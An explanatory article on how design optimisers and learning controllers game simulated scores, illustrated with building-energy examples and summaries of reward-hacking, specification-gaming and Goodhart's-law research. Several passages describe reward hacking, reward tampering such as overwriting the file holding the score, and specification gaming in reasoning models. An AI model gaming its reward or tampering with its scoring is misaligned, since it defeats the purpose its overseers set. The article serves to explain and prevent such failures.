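# How design optimisers game simulated scores, and how engineers stop them

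## What does it mean for an optimiser to game a simulated score?

Design optimisation uses software to search for the best version of a design. Engineers tell the software which features it may change and which number it should raise or lower. A simulator, a program that predicts how a design would perform, calculates that number for each candidate. The result is often better than anything a person would have found by hand. Sometimes, though, the software games its score, which means it finds a design that scores very well but does not serve its intended purpose.

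An engineer might ask software to design an office building that minimises simulated heating energy over a year. The software can choose the insulation thickness, the window area and a thermostat setting between 16 and 23 °C. It returns a design with the thermostat at 16 °C. The simulated heating energy is very low, but the office would be uncomfortably cold for the staff.

Nothing malfunctioned here, because a cooler room does need less heating. Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026) set out the simplest thermal model of a room in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, a review of heating and ventilation control. In this model, the heat needed to hold a steady temperature is the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures divided by the thermal resistance of the building's shell, minus the heat from the sun and the occupants. Suppose that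 it is 6 °C outside, and ignore the sun and the occupants. Lowering the indoor temperature from 21 °C to 16 °C reduces the difference from 15 degrees to 10, so the heating falls by a third. To get the same saving from insulation, the engineer would have to raise the thermal resistance by half, which costs money. Papadopoulos and Azar (2016) point out in *Optimizing HVAC Operation in Commercial Buildings* that new thermostat settings save energy at no extra financial cost, but they warn that the consequences for other aspects of a building's performance were unclear.

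### The loop

The software in this example is an optimiser, which is any procedure that searches for the design or control rule with the best score. Optimisers range from methods that follow a slope downhill to AI agents that run simulators themselves. This one works in a loop. It chooses values for the design variables, which are the features it may change, and the simulator predicts a year of temperatures and energy use for that design. The optimiser then reads the score (here, annual heating energy) and checks the constraints, which are conditions that every acceptable design must meet whatever its score, such as a limit on construction cost. It revises the variables and repeats the loop, typically until no small change improves the score.

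Holst, in *Using Whole Building Simulation Models and Optimizing Procedures to Optimize Building Envelope*, ran this loop in 2003 on an existing school of 461 square metres in Trondheim, Norway. An optimiser called GenOpt wrote input files for EnergyPlus, a whole-building simulator, launched it, read the result and chose the next inputs. It could change fourteen design variables, including window heights, types of glass, insulation thicknesses and the temperature at night. After 122 simulations and about twelve hours on a desktop computer, it reached a design that used 168 kWh per square metre a year, 22.5% less than the 217 for the school as designed. Holst did not let the optimiser change the ventilation rate, because air quality matters for learning. He also added a penalty for predicted discomfort to the score, to discourage the optimiser from saving energy by making the pupils less comfortable.

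The school also shows why engineers use simulation, since nobody can build 122 schools to compare them. Even on a computer, trying every design is impractical. Fourteen variables with three values each give almost 4.8 million combinations, which would take more than fifty years to simulate at Holst's pace of roughly six minutes each. An optimiser needs to run only a tiny fraction of these simulations because it uses each result to guide its next proposal. Simulation is also useful for developing controllers that learn by trial and error. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues note that errors in an occupied building are costly, so developers usually train such controllers in a simulator first.

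The optimiser is fast, but it lacks an engineer's judgement. In conventional design, an engineer judges each candidate using everything they know about buildings. Martins and Ning explain in *Engineering Design Optimization* that in design optimisation, the evaluation rests strictly on the numerical values of the score and the constraints. An engineer revising the office by hand would have stopped lowering the thermostat at about 19 °C without needing a rule, but the optimiser stops there only if a written rule makes it.

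### The problem as the optimiser receives it

Engineers write the task in a standard form:

minimise f(x) subject to g(x) ≤ 0

Here x is the list of design variables, which for the office are insulation thickness, window area and thermostat setting. Each variable usually has bounds, such as 16 and 23 °C for the thermostat setting. The function f gives a design's score, and computing it requires running the simulator. To maximise a quantity, engineers minimise its negative. The function g has one entry for each constraint, and a constraint is met when its entry is zero or less. A budget of €200,000 becomes construction cost minus 200,000, and a minimum of 20 °C during working hours would become 20 minus the lowest temperature in those hours. A design that meets every constraint is feasible, and the optimiser returns the feasible design with the lowest f it can find.

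An optimiser's result usually depends heavily on its constraints. Parkinson, Balling and Hedengren (2013), in *Optimization Methods for Engineering Design*, illustrate this with a truss of two steel tubes. When they reduce the thickness of the tube wall from 0.15 to 0.10 inches, the weight drops from 36 to 24 pounds, but the stress and the deflection under load both rise by half. If the score were weight alone, with no constraints, a thinner wall would always score better. With limits on stress, buckling and deflection, and with height and diameter as the design variables, the lightest truss is where the buckling limit and the deflection limit meet. Both constraints are active, which means that the best design meets them with no margin and that relaxing them would allow a lighter truss. Parkinson and colleagues also explain that the load itself must never be a design variable, because the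 optimiser would drive it to zero and the truss would have nothing to support.

Anything the client needs from the design can therefore influence the search only through f, g, or the choice and bounds of x. Martins and Ning warn that an optimiser "tends to exploit any weaknesses you might have in your formulation or model", and they think it unlikely that a first formulation will yield a valid and practical design. They advise designers to ask, whenever a variable ends up at its bound, why the bound is there. They are mainly concerned with bounds that needlessly exclude better designs, but the question is also useful for the office. The 16 °C bound was the only thing keeping the office from getting colder, and whoever set it may never have thought of it as a comfort requirement.

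The formula for f can also misstate the goal, even when everyone agrees on what the goal is. Schilt, Meister and Schuetz (2026), in *Reducing Building Heat Demand Through Intelligent Control*, gave two controllers the same simulated house in Zurich, the same six days and the same temperature limits. One controller minimised the square of the heating power. The other minimised the squared distance from a target temperature. Both stayed within the limits, but the controller meant to save heat used 603 kWh and the one meant to provide comfort used 590. Schilt and colleagues suggest that squaring the power caused this. An hour at 10 kW adds 100 to such a score, while two hours at 5 kW add only 50, although both deliver 10 kWh. So the first controller avoided high power (it peaked at 7.1 kW, while the other repeatedly hit the 10 kW maximum) and kept the house slightly warmer on average. A 2% gap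 in one simulated house does not show which controller is better in general, but it does show that the search did not minimise total energy, which was not in the formula.

### Three ways to get a good score and a bad design

A good score can go with a bad design for three different reasons, which call for different repairs.

A requirement may be missing from the problem. For example, the score and constraints for the office at 16 °C cover heating energy and construction cost, but not whether anyone is warm.

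A score may include a requirement but set too small a penalty for violating it. Scores for building controllers often add up two terms, the cost of energy and the number of degrees by which rooms stray outside an acceptable range, each multiplied by a weight. Suppose the penalty is 10 cents for every hour that a room is one degree too cold, and the heat to prevent it costs 30 cents. Leaving the room cold then gives the better score, even with the penalty. The ratio of the weights determines how the controller balances energy savings against comfort, and a learning controller, in the words of Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues, "maximises the reward exactly as written". There is no natural exchange rate between energy and discomfort, and Holst set the steepness of his discomfort penalty by trial and error.

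The simulator may also model the design inaccurately. If its library lists one type of glass as twice as insulating as the real product, the optimiser will fill the façade with that glass, and the finished office will lose more heat than the simulation predicted. Martins and Ning give a more extreme example from structural design. An engineer forgets to set a lower bound on thickness, and the optimiser arrives at negative thicknesses because the formula gives them negative weight.

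A more accurate simulator would not fix the office at 16 °C. It would predict the cold more precisely, but the score still wouldn't account for it. A strict temperature constraint would do little to stop an optimiser from exploiting the faulty glass entry, because the constraint is checked with the same simulator, which wrongly predicts warm rooms. An engineer who sees only a suspiciously good score cannot yet tell which repair to make.

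### What does not count as gaming

Gaming a score means improving it in a way that defeats its purpose. Many odd or unwelcome results fall outside that definition.

Some designs that look like gaming are honest trade-offs. Holst's best design for the school more than doubled the energy for cooling, from 10.1 to 21.5 kWh per square metre, while heating fell from 99.8 to 42.5. The score counted both, as the school's owner would, so the rise in cooling alone doesn't make the design a failure. Likewise, a client who hears what a setting of 20 °C instead of 21 °C would save, and agrees to it, knowingly accepts the cooler rooms.

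Gaming a score is different from failing to find a good design. When the score has several local minima (designs that beat all their neighbours but are not necessarily the best overall), no algorithm can guarantee to find the best one, and an optimiser may stop at a mediocre design with a mediocre score. To game the score, an optimiser has to find a design that scores well. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) observe in *Specification gaming* that a very good algorithm can find an intricate unintended solution that a weaker one would have missed, so stating the task correctly may matter more as algorithms improve.

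Surprising solutions are the hardest to classify. Krakovna and colleagues, at the AI company DeepMind, contrast two examples. In its match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played move 37, which startled experts and proved pivotal. A simulated robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and its score was the height of the red block's bottom face. It flipped the red block upside down, which raised that face without any stacking. Krakovna and colleagues place the two solutions at opposite ends of a spectrum but concede that they have no objective way to tell them apart. In engineering, the practical test is whether the design meets all the client's requirements, including unwritten ones.

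Holst's school is a borderline case. When he varied only the interior material, light plasterboard gave lower energy use than brick or concrete, which he had not expected. He attributed this to the rooms being colder on average during the heating season, but an average does not show when they were colder. If it was at night, when the school was empty, plasterboard is simply a good find, but if it was during lessons, some of the saving came from leaving pupils in colder rooms.

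### Where the names come from

The same problem occurs in machine learning, where the score is called the reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists "reward hacking" among five research problems about accidents, and presents it as a generalisation of wireheading, in which a system tampers with its own reward signal. It also describes an older example from design by computer, in which a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection, was supposed to produce a circuit that kept time. It produced a radio that picked up the regular emissions of a nearby PC.

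Their list had a separate entry for "negative side effects", where a score covers one aspect of the world and leaves out the rest. The cold office arguably belongs there. Later authors used different categories. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) split reward hacking into reward gaming, which exploits a mistake in how the reward is defined, and reward tampering, which interferes with the process that computes it. An optimiser that overwrote the file containing the energy total would be tampering. Krakovna and colleagues defined specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They counted the training environment as part of the specification so that their collection of around 60 examples could include exploits of simulator bugs.

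*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem mathematically, by comparing a proxy, the reward that the system optimises, with the true reward that people care about. The proxy is unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. If the system may follow any rule, including rules that act partly at random, two rewards meet this condition only when one of them is constant, which makes it useless as a target.

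None of these terms implies intent by the optimiser. The office optimiser, for example, only compared the energy totals at 17 °C and 16 °C and kept the smaller one. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the behaviour to a misspecified task, not a flaw in the algorithm. Amodei and colleagues write that, for the system, a loophole is "simply how the environment works". Even for current language models, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) counts an action as gaming if it scores highly and the developers or users did not intend it, whatever went on inside the model.

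## Why does optimisation degrade what the score leaves out?

The office optimiser saved heating energy by reducing warmth, which its task didn't measure. The same thing can happen wherever a measured quantity and an unmeasured one share a limited resource, such as money, space, weight, energy or time. Once the resource is fully used, the optimiser can raise the measured quantity only by taking resources from the unmeasured one, and nothing in the search prevents this.

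### A budget split between two needs

Suppose a company has €100,000 to renovate an office and wants both insulation and soundproofing. Let a be the spending on insulation and b the spending on soundproofing, in units of €10,000, so that a + b = 10. Suppose also that the true value of the renovation to the company is

U = ln a + ln b

Because value is logarithmic, doubling the spending on either item always adds the same value, so the first euros do far more good than the last. But the score is only *a*, because the company has an energy model and no noise model. The first plan puts 2 into insulation and 8 into soundproofing, and the optimiser then moves money towards insulation.

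| Insulation (a), which is also the score | Soundproofing (b) | True value (U) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 3 | 7 | 3.04 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.18 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 6 | 4 | 3.18 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |

At first the company gains, because the first €10,000 that the optimiser moves increases the insulation by half and reduces the soundproofing by only an eighth. The true value peaks at an even split. At a = 8 the renovation is worth the same as at the start, although the score has quadrupled. At a = 9.9 only €1,000 is left for soundproofing, and as b approaches zero the true value falls without limit.

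As a increases, U changes at the rate 1/a − 1/b, which is positive while a is smaller than b and negative afterwards. The score rises at the same rate on both sides of U's peak, so an engineer who watches only the score cannot see where the peak is. Checking U itself doesn't help much if the checks come early. An engineer who measured U at a = 3, 4 and 5 would find an improvement every time, but would be badly wrong to conclude that a = 9 must be better still. Skalse and colleagues point to two sets of machine-learning experiments with a similar pattern, in which the true reward first rose along with the proxy, then suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising.

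### Why the search goes to the limit

The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that if the objective depends on only some of the variables, an optimiser "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". He said that if people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, the world has several attributes, each with a lower bound, and people want more of each. A cost function that rises with every attribute determines which combinations are feasible, as the budget does in the renovation. The proxy rises with some of the attributes and does not depend on the rest. The optimiser improves the proxy step by step towards the highest value it can reach. Under these assumptions, if the process settles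 on a final state, every attribute left out of the proxy is at its lower bound.

To prove this, suppose the final state still had some of an ignored attribute to spare. The optimiser could give up a little of it and spend the freed resource on an attribute in the proxy. That would raise the proxy, so the state was not final. In the renovation, the same argument applies to every €1,000 of soundproofing, including the last.

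Russell's "often" is a necessary qualifier, because optimisation doesn't push a variable in any particular direction if it neither affects the score nor uses a scarce resource. The colour of the office walls, for example, would stay wherever the search happened to leave it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell rule out such cases by assuming that more of any attribute always uses up some of a limited resource.

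### When the loss outweighs the gain

Driving an attribute to its lower bound may not reduce true utility overall, since gains elsewhere might outweigh the loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore need a further condition for their main theorem. For every level of true utility, the set of feasible states that are at least that good must be compact, which means that it is bounded and includes its own edges. Roughly, changing the state far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or worse than that level. Provided that an ignored attribute can fall far enough, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually takes true utility below any given level if and only if this condition holds.

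Diminishing returns are usually enough to meet the condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as the utility gained from a little more of it, divided by the extra cost. In the renovation, the sensitivities are 1/a and 1/b. Compactness follows if utility and cost are each a sum of separate terms, one per attribute, each sensitivity falls towards zero as its attribute grows, and the cost per extra unit of an attribute never approaches zero.

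Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four quantities may add up to at most 100. The best choice is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the score is the sum of revenue and engagement alone, the optimum is about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. When the researchers simulated optimising such a score, true utility rose, levelled off and then fell quickly. Whichever two quantities the score included, the designer eventually ended up worse off than at the start.

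The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, accepts the first theorem but argues that compactness is too weak a condition for the second, because it guarantees harm only if the lower bounds are low enough. In his counterexample, true utility is x + y, the proxy is x, and the feasible states satisfy 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, where neither x nor y can go below zero. If the search starts from (2, 2), it stops near (4.25, 0), where y reaches its lower bound, and true utility rises slightly from 4 to 4.25. Starting from (3, 3), it ends at the same point, but true utility falls from 6 to 4.25.

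Neth also thinks compactness is too strong, because it excludes every utility function that has a floor. A proxy can surely fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. He proposes two replacements. Under Minimal Balance, the best feasible states all keep some ignored attribute above its minimum, so the proxy's optimum is never the true optimum. Under Actual Balance, some ignored attribute is above its minimum today, and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's, so optimising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than if they had done nothing.

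Actual Balance is the more useful condition for engineers because they can check it without writing down a utility function. For the office, they would ask whether the existing design is better than every affordable design at 16 °C, however little energy those would use. Most employers would say it is. However, Neth's results and the original theorems concern only where the search ends, so they don't predict how soon the decline begins.

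### Remedies in the model

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose holding every ignored attribute at its current level. The optimiser can then use only spare resources, so each gain on a suitably chosen proxy is a gain in true utility. If the renovation began with a = 2, b = 4 and €40,000 unspent, an optimiser that had to leave b alone could raise a to 6, increasing U from 2.08 to 3.18. The original plan spends the whole budget, so the optimiser would have no money left to raise a. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that it is hard to make a system avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

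They also propose that people review the proxy as the search proceeds, each time scoring the attributes that currently have the highest sensitivity. At a = 2 the sensitivity of insulation is 0.5 and that of soundproofing is 0.125, so insulation belongs in the score. At a = 5 both are 0.2, and the company should stop the search. True utility is certain to improve between reviews if the optimiser moves slowly enough and everything it takes from an ignored attribute goes to a scored one. Without the second condition, the optimiser might destroy a great deal of soundproofing for a tiny gain in insulation, and the only safe policy would be never to start it.

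In the theory, the two remedies work best together: people score only the most and least sensitive attributes, hold the others fixed, and review often. If utility is concave and cost is convex (roughly, returns diminish and marginal costs rise), this process converges to the best feasible state.

Neth objects that this requires people to measure every attribute and its sensitivity, and that anyone who could do so would hardly need a proxy. He suggests stopping when true utility starts to fall and then looking for a better proxy. People would then need to know only whether things are getting better or worse, though he admits that even this can be hard to tell when effects are delayed or have other causes. It is harder still in design work, because nobody is using the office during the search and so nobody can report that it is noisy.

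### Can an incomplete score be safe?

Skalse and colleagues set a stricter standard for calling a proxy unhackable, one that rules out even harmful changes no search would make. If the system may follow any policy (a rule for choosing actions), including partly random ones, two rewards that each score some policies higher than others meet this standard only if they rank all policies in the same order.

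Suppose the true reward and the proxy agree on which policies are best and worst, but disagree about a third. Its true reward equals that of a gamble with a 40% chance of the best policy and a 60% chance of the worst, while its proxy reward equals that of a gamble with a 60% chance of the best and a 40% chance of the worst. Switching from an even gamble between best and worst to the third policy then raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. Such reversals are impossible only if the two rewards place every policy at the same point between worst and best, in which case they rank all policies identically. Skalse and colleagues show that the problem remains even among policies that do nearly as well as possible on the proxy.

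If the list of policies is finite, however, some informative but incomplete proxy is always unhackable. In one of their examples, a robot may clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A score that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen together, which is worth twice as much. In this example, a score can safely omit rooms as long as their combined worth is no more than that of the least valuable room it counts.

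The robot example also shows why a hackable score may do no harm. If the robot has time for every room, the owner loses nothing when it cleans the attic. The owner loses only if the attic takes time the robot would otherwise have spent on the other rooms. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable score is far from certain to be hacked, and they cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising an imperfect proxy led to hacking in five of nine settings.

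*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a looser definition, closer to Neth's Actual Balance. It takes a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some base policy, and calls optimising it reward hacking only if the true reward ends up lower than under that policy. In the renovation example, the insulation score is hackable by the standard of Skalse and colleagues because U falls after a = 5. Under the looser definition, with the first plan as the baseline, hacking begins only after a = 8. A company that stopped at 7 would have a better office than it first planned, but not as good as if it had stopped at 5.

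### Goodhart's law

This family of problems is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, he observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". People now usually shorten this to say that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways the relationship between a measure and a goal can break down.

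In the regressional variant, the measure equals the goal plus noise, so picking the highest measurements also picks lucky errors. This matters most when the simulator is unreliable. In the extremal variant, optimisation moves into a region where the relationship between the measure and the goal changes. In the renovation example, true value rises with insulation spending between 2 and 5, then falls as spending increases further. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low in winds above its design limit, so the usual relationship between measured wind speed and damage no longer holds in a storm. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that the extremal variant is harder to anticipate than the regressional one because the change can be sharp.

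In the causal variant, an intervention breaks the link between a measure and the goal. Someone might use measured wind speeds to site windmills and then build so many that they slow the wind. The cold office is arguably another case. Among existing offices, those with low heating bills may well be the comfortable ones, because good insulation both saves energy and prevents draughts. An optimiser that lowers the thermostat cuts the bill without improving the insulation, so the lower bill is no longer a sign of comfort.

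The adversarial variant involves another party with its own goals. In the standard example, which may be legend, people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. An ordinary design optimiser has no goals apart from its score, so the other three variants explain most of what it does. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful, and that selecting for noise does not seem to be what the original law was about.

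These categories explain how the relationship between a measure and a goal breaks, but not how much damage follows. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the damage depends on how often the gap between the measure and the goal is extremely large, which is known as the tail of the gap's distribution. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm, and long tails make the strong form more likely.

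### How much must the score contain?

Two recent results suggest that improving a score gradually may not be enough. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers a score that is correct except that it gives a small reward for an intermediate step. In its example, reaching the final goal earns a large reward M, but the system must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can earn anything again. The faulty score gives M/20 for every moment spent at the intermediate step. The best policy under that score is to stay there forever, because the average reward is higher. The small error therefore diverts all of the system's time, which is the shared resource in this example.

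Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information about people's preferences an objective that judges only outcomes must contain to be safe for a very capable system. Their lower bound is the product of two factors. The first grows with the number of bits needed to identify a single safe outcome. The second is one divided by the probability that the outcome most likely to be attainable turns out to be so. If that probability is one in a million, the designer in effect has to specify about a million safe outcomes, because most of them will turn out to be out of reach. Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can usually patch any particular failure once they know about it, but argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

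The proof assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of another. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by letting the system generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, and argue that the requirement can still be enormous. But the result matters little for an office with three bounded design variables, where an engineer can learn a lot about 18 °C from what people think of 17 °C and 19 °C. It matters more for a system that can act in many ways its designers never considered.

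### When the argument fails

Not every imperfect score leads to a bad design. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simple example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Its numbers are all wrong, but it ranks every option correctly, so optimising it does no harm. The paper also cites work by Khalaf and colleagues on four patterns that true reward may follow as optimisation increases: rising throughout, rising and then falling, falling from the start, or falling and then recovering.

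The shared-resource argument fails if the omitted quantity improves with the score. If the insulation boards also block street noise well enough that the office needs no separate soundproofing, every extra board makes the office both warmer and quieter. The argument can also fail when the two quantities compete, if the scored one is always worth more. Neth gives a case in which x and y share a budget of 5, true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. Moving one unit of budget from x to y subtracts 1 from true utility and adds 2, so the proxy and true utility reach their maximum together.

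A weak search may stop before the decline begins. Marklund and colleagues prove, in what they call Goldilocks' Law, that however little information about people's preferences a proxy is allowed to carry, some proxy within that limit improves on the baseline under some limited amount of optimisation pressure. The theorem requires only that the baseline policies sometimes differ in how good they turn out to be. It does not identify a suitable proxy or amount of pressure for a particular task.

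Diminishing returns on the score may not protect what it leaves out. Suppose the renovation is scored by ln a instead of a, so that each extra €10,000 of insulation adds less than the one before. An optimiser that takes every gain, however small, still spends the whole budget on insulation. If it instead moves €10,000 at a time and stops when the next move would add less than 0.2 to the score, it stops at a = 5, which happens to be the best design. With a threshold of 0.1, it again spends everything on insulation and leaves nothing for soundproofing.

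A narrow design range can also prevent the harm. If the walls have room for only €70,000 of insulation, a cannot exceed 7. The optimiser still maximises a, so it ends at a = 7 and b = 3, where U is 3.04, compared with 2.77 at the start. The company has missed the best design but is better off than under its first plan, and any limit between 2 and 8 would have prevented a net loss. But the limit has nothing to do with noise, so nobody would think of noise when changing it. If a later project has thicker walls and the limit rises to 9.5, the same optimiser with the same score reduces U to 1.56.

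## How does an energy optimiser save energy at the occupants' expense?

Heating, cooling and ventilation use energy mainly to keep people comfortable, so an optimiser can cut a building's energy use either by delivering the same comfort more efficiently or by delivering less comfort. Delivering less comfort is often easier, and an optimiser can do it in at least five ways.

### Five levers

The most direct way is to widen the setpoints, as in the cold office, by heating to a lower temperature in winter and cooling to a higher one in summer. Each extra degree saves more energy but leaves everyone in the building less comfortable for the whole season. Researchers sometimes let an optimiser choose from a wide range of setpoints. In *Reinforcement Learning (RL) Meets Urban Climate Modeling* (2025), a learning controller could choose any heating setpoint from 10 to 20 °C and any cooling setpoint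 from 25 to 35 °C. Only the discomfort term in its reward discouraged it from letting rooms drift between 10 and 35 °C.

Late preheating is harder to notice. A building that cools down overnight may take hours to warm up again, and the longer it stays cool, the less heat it loses. Starting the boiler at 7:30 instead of 5:00 therefore saves energy, but the first people to arrive are cold until the rooms warm up. In *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026) simulated a house in Brussels with slow underfloor heating. Its standard controller had no forecast of when the family would be home, so it never heated in advance. Over two weeks, it accumulated 59.1 kelvin-hours of discomfort on average (one kelvin-hour is one hour spent one degree outside the acceptable range). About half of this, 29.3 kelvin-hours, fell within two hours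 of a switch between the range for an empty house and the range for an occupied one. The cause there was a simple controller, but an optimiser could also heat late to save energy if its score left out the discomfort.

An optimiser can save heating energy by cutting ventilation, which makes the air staler without changing its temperature. In winter, the heating has to warm the fresh air that comes in. Talami, Wright and Howard (2025), in *Evaluating the effectiveness, reliability and efficiency of a multi-objective sequential optimization approach*, modelled an office in Nottingham with about 30 people and 10 litres of fresh air per person per second. When it is 15 degrees colder outside than inside, warming that much air takes about 5.4 kW, unless the building recovers heat from the outgoing air. Halving the airflow would save 2.7 kW. But someone at a desk exhales roughly 0.005 litres of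 carbon dioxide per second, so the room's CO₂ level would settle at about 1,000 parts per million (ppm) above the outdoor level instead of 500.

An optimiser that designs the building as well as its controls can also choose a smaller boiler or chiller. Smaller equipment costs less to buy and may use less energy, because a 20 kW boiler cannot deliver 30 kW on the coldest day of the year. The occupants notice only in extreme weather, and mostly in the rooms that lose heat fastest. Energy Code Ace's *2.4 Unmet Load Hours*, part of a Californian compliance manual, lists undersized fans, coils, furnaces and air conditioners among the reasons rooms miss their setpoints.

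Finally, an optimiser can shrink the windows or shade them more heavily. In the Nottingham model, a square metre of standard double glazing loses more than seven times as much heat as a square metre of wall. Replacing glass with wall therefore cuts heating, and heavier shading cuts cooling, but the occupants get less daylight and less of a view. *Response Surface Methodology coupled with desirability functions for multi-objective optimization* (2024) makes this trade-off explicit by treating overheating hours and useful daylight as separate objectives.

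A score can even favour a dark building. In the Nottingham office, the lamps dim as daylight approaches 300 lux, and they warm the room while they are on. Talami and colleagues scored heating energy but not the electricity for lighting. In a design with less daylight, the lamps would therefore supply more of the heat, and the score would not include the electricity they used.

### Measuring whether a room is comfortable

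To stop an optimiser from saving energy in these ways, engineers have to measure comfort and include it in the score or the constraints. They can measure it in several ways, but an optimiser can exploit a gap in each.

The simplest measure is a comfort band, the range of indoor temperatures considered acceptable while people are present. BOPTEST, a set of simulated buildings for comparing controllers, includes a house whose band is 21 to 24 °C when it is occupied and 15 to 30 °C when it is empty, according to *How to Effectively Manage the Energy in Residential Systems* (2026). In winter, an optimiser that saves heat will hold such a house at 21 °C whenever anyone is home. This is fine if whoever set the band considered 21 °C a normal temperature, but if they meant it as the lowest tolerable one, the family will live at the limit of what is tolerable all winter.

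A more elaborate measure is the predicted mean vote, or PMV, which the Danish researcher Povl Ole Fanger published in 1970. It estimates how a large group of people would rate a room on average, on a scale from −3 (cold) to +3 (hot). The calculation uses six inputs: air temperature, the temperature of the surrounding surfaces, air speed, humidity, clothing and physical activity. The current international standard, ISO's *Ergonomics of the thermal environment* (2025), covers both PMV and the predicted percentage of dissatisfied people, or PPD. The usual formula linking them is

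PPD = 100 − 95 · exp(−0.03353 · PMV⁴ − 0.2179 · PMV²)

Even at a PMV of 0, the formula predicts that 5% of people will be dissatisfied. The figure rises to 10% at ±0.5, 26% at ±1 and 77% at ±2. According to RWTH Aachen, a German university, the ISO standard recommends a PPD of no more than about 10%, which is why engineers commonly limit PMV to ±0.5.

An optimiser can meet this limit by keeping PMV at −0.5 all winter, but twice as many people are then dissatisfied as at a PMV of 0. The simulation also relies on an assumption about what occupants wear, and assuming thicker clothing makes a colder room acceptable. If clothing were a design variable, the optimiser would choose the thickest clothing allowed. Clothing should therefore be fixed outside the search, for the same reason as the load on the truss.

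PMV also describes a group, not an individual. RWTH Aachen reports that studies in East Asia, South America and Germany found different relationships between PMV and dissatisfaction, perhaps partly because some people like to feel slightly warm or cool. ISS (2025), Serbia's standards institute, says the ISO standard applies to "healthy men and women", so an optimiser could meet the PMV limit in a nursing home and still leave many residents cold.

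Adaptive comfort models set higher temperature limits in warmer weather, because people who can open their windows tolerate warmer rooms then. In the American comfort standard, ASHRAE 55, the ideal indoor temperature is 17.8 °C plus 0.31 times the recent average outdoor temperature, and about 80% of people should accept anything within 3.5 degrees of it. After a week averaging 25 °C outdoors, the upper limit is therefore about 29 °C. An engineer who applied this limit to an office with sealed windows, instead of a fixed limit of 26 °C, could remove many hours of reported overheating without changing the building. Some tools also ignore how far a room is outside the limits. DesignBuilder, a program for modelling buildings, reports whether each occupied summer hour is inside or outside the adaptive limits, so 30 °C and 36 °C would both count as outside.

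### Adding up a year

These measures describe a single moment, but an optimiser needs a total for the whole year. One common total is unmet hours, the simulated hours when a heated or cooled space misses its temperature setpoint by more than a set tolerance. Some energy codes limit unmet hours.

The largest gap in that definition comes from its reliance on the setpoint. An office set to 16 °C and held there has no unmet hours, even though the setting is too low for the staff. The count only detects failures to hold the setpoint, such as those caused by an undersized boiler.

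The number of unmet hours also depends on the tolerance, which is how far a room can stray from its setpoint before the hour counts. *Unmet Load Hours*, from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, gives a default of 0.2 °C for EnergyPlus, the simulator that Holst used. A post on Unmet Hours, a question-and-answer site for building modellers, gives 0.556 °C for a set of American reference buildings. A room that sits 0.4 °C below its setpoint all winter would have thousands of unmet hours under the first tolerance and none under the second. Another edition of the Californian manual on Energy Code Ace counts an hour only if the room is outside the tolerance for the entire hour. Under that rule, an optimiser could let a room go cold for 50 minutes of each hour and warm it for the other ten without adding any unmet hours.

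Degree-hours measure how far a room strays from the band as well as for how long. IBPSA's *Core KPI Specification and Calculation*, which sets out the official BOPTEST formulas, defines thermal discomfort in this way. (IBPSA is an international association for building simulation.) Suppose that two designs for the office perform as follows over a year:

| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Hours outside the band | 100 | 500 |
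| Distance outside the band | 5 K | 1 K |
| Degree-hours | 500 | 500 |
| Sum of squared distances | 2,500 | 500 |

Design A is much too cold for about two and a half working weeks, while Design B is slightly too cold for about a quarter of the working year. Both have the same total in degree-hours, so an optimiser would choose whichever used less energy. A would look five times better if the score counted hours of violation, and B would look five times better if it squared each hour's temperature shortfall. *Building2Building* (2026), a large benchmark for learning controllers, uses squared distances from a target temperature.

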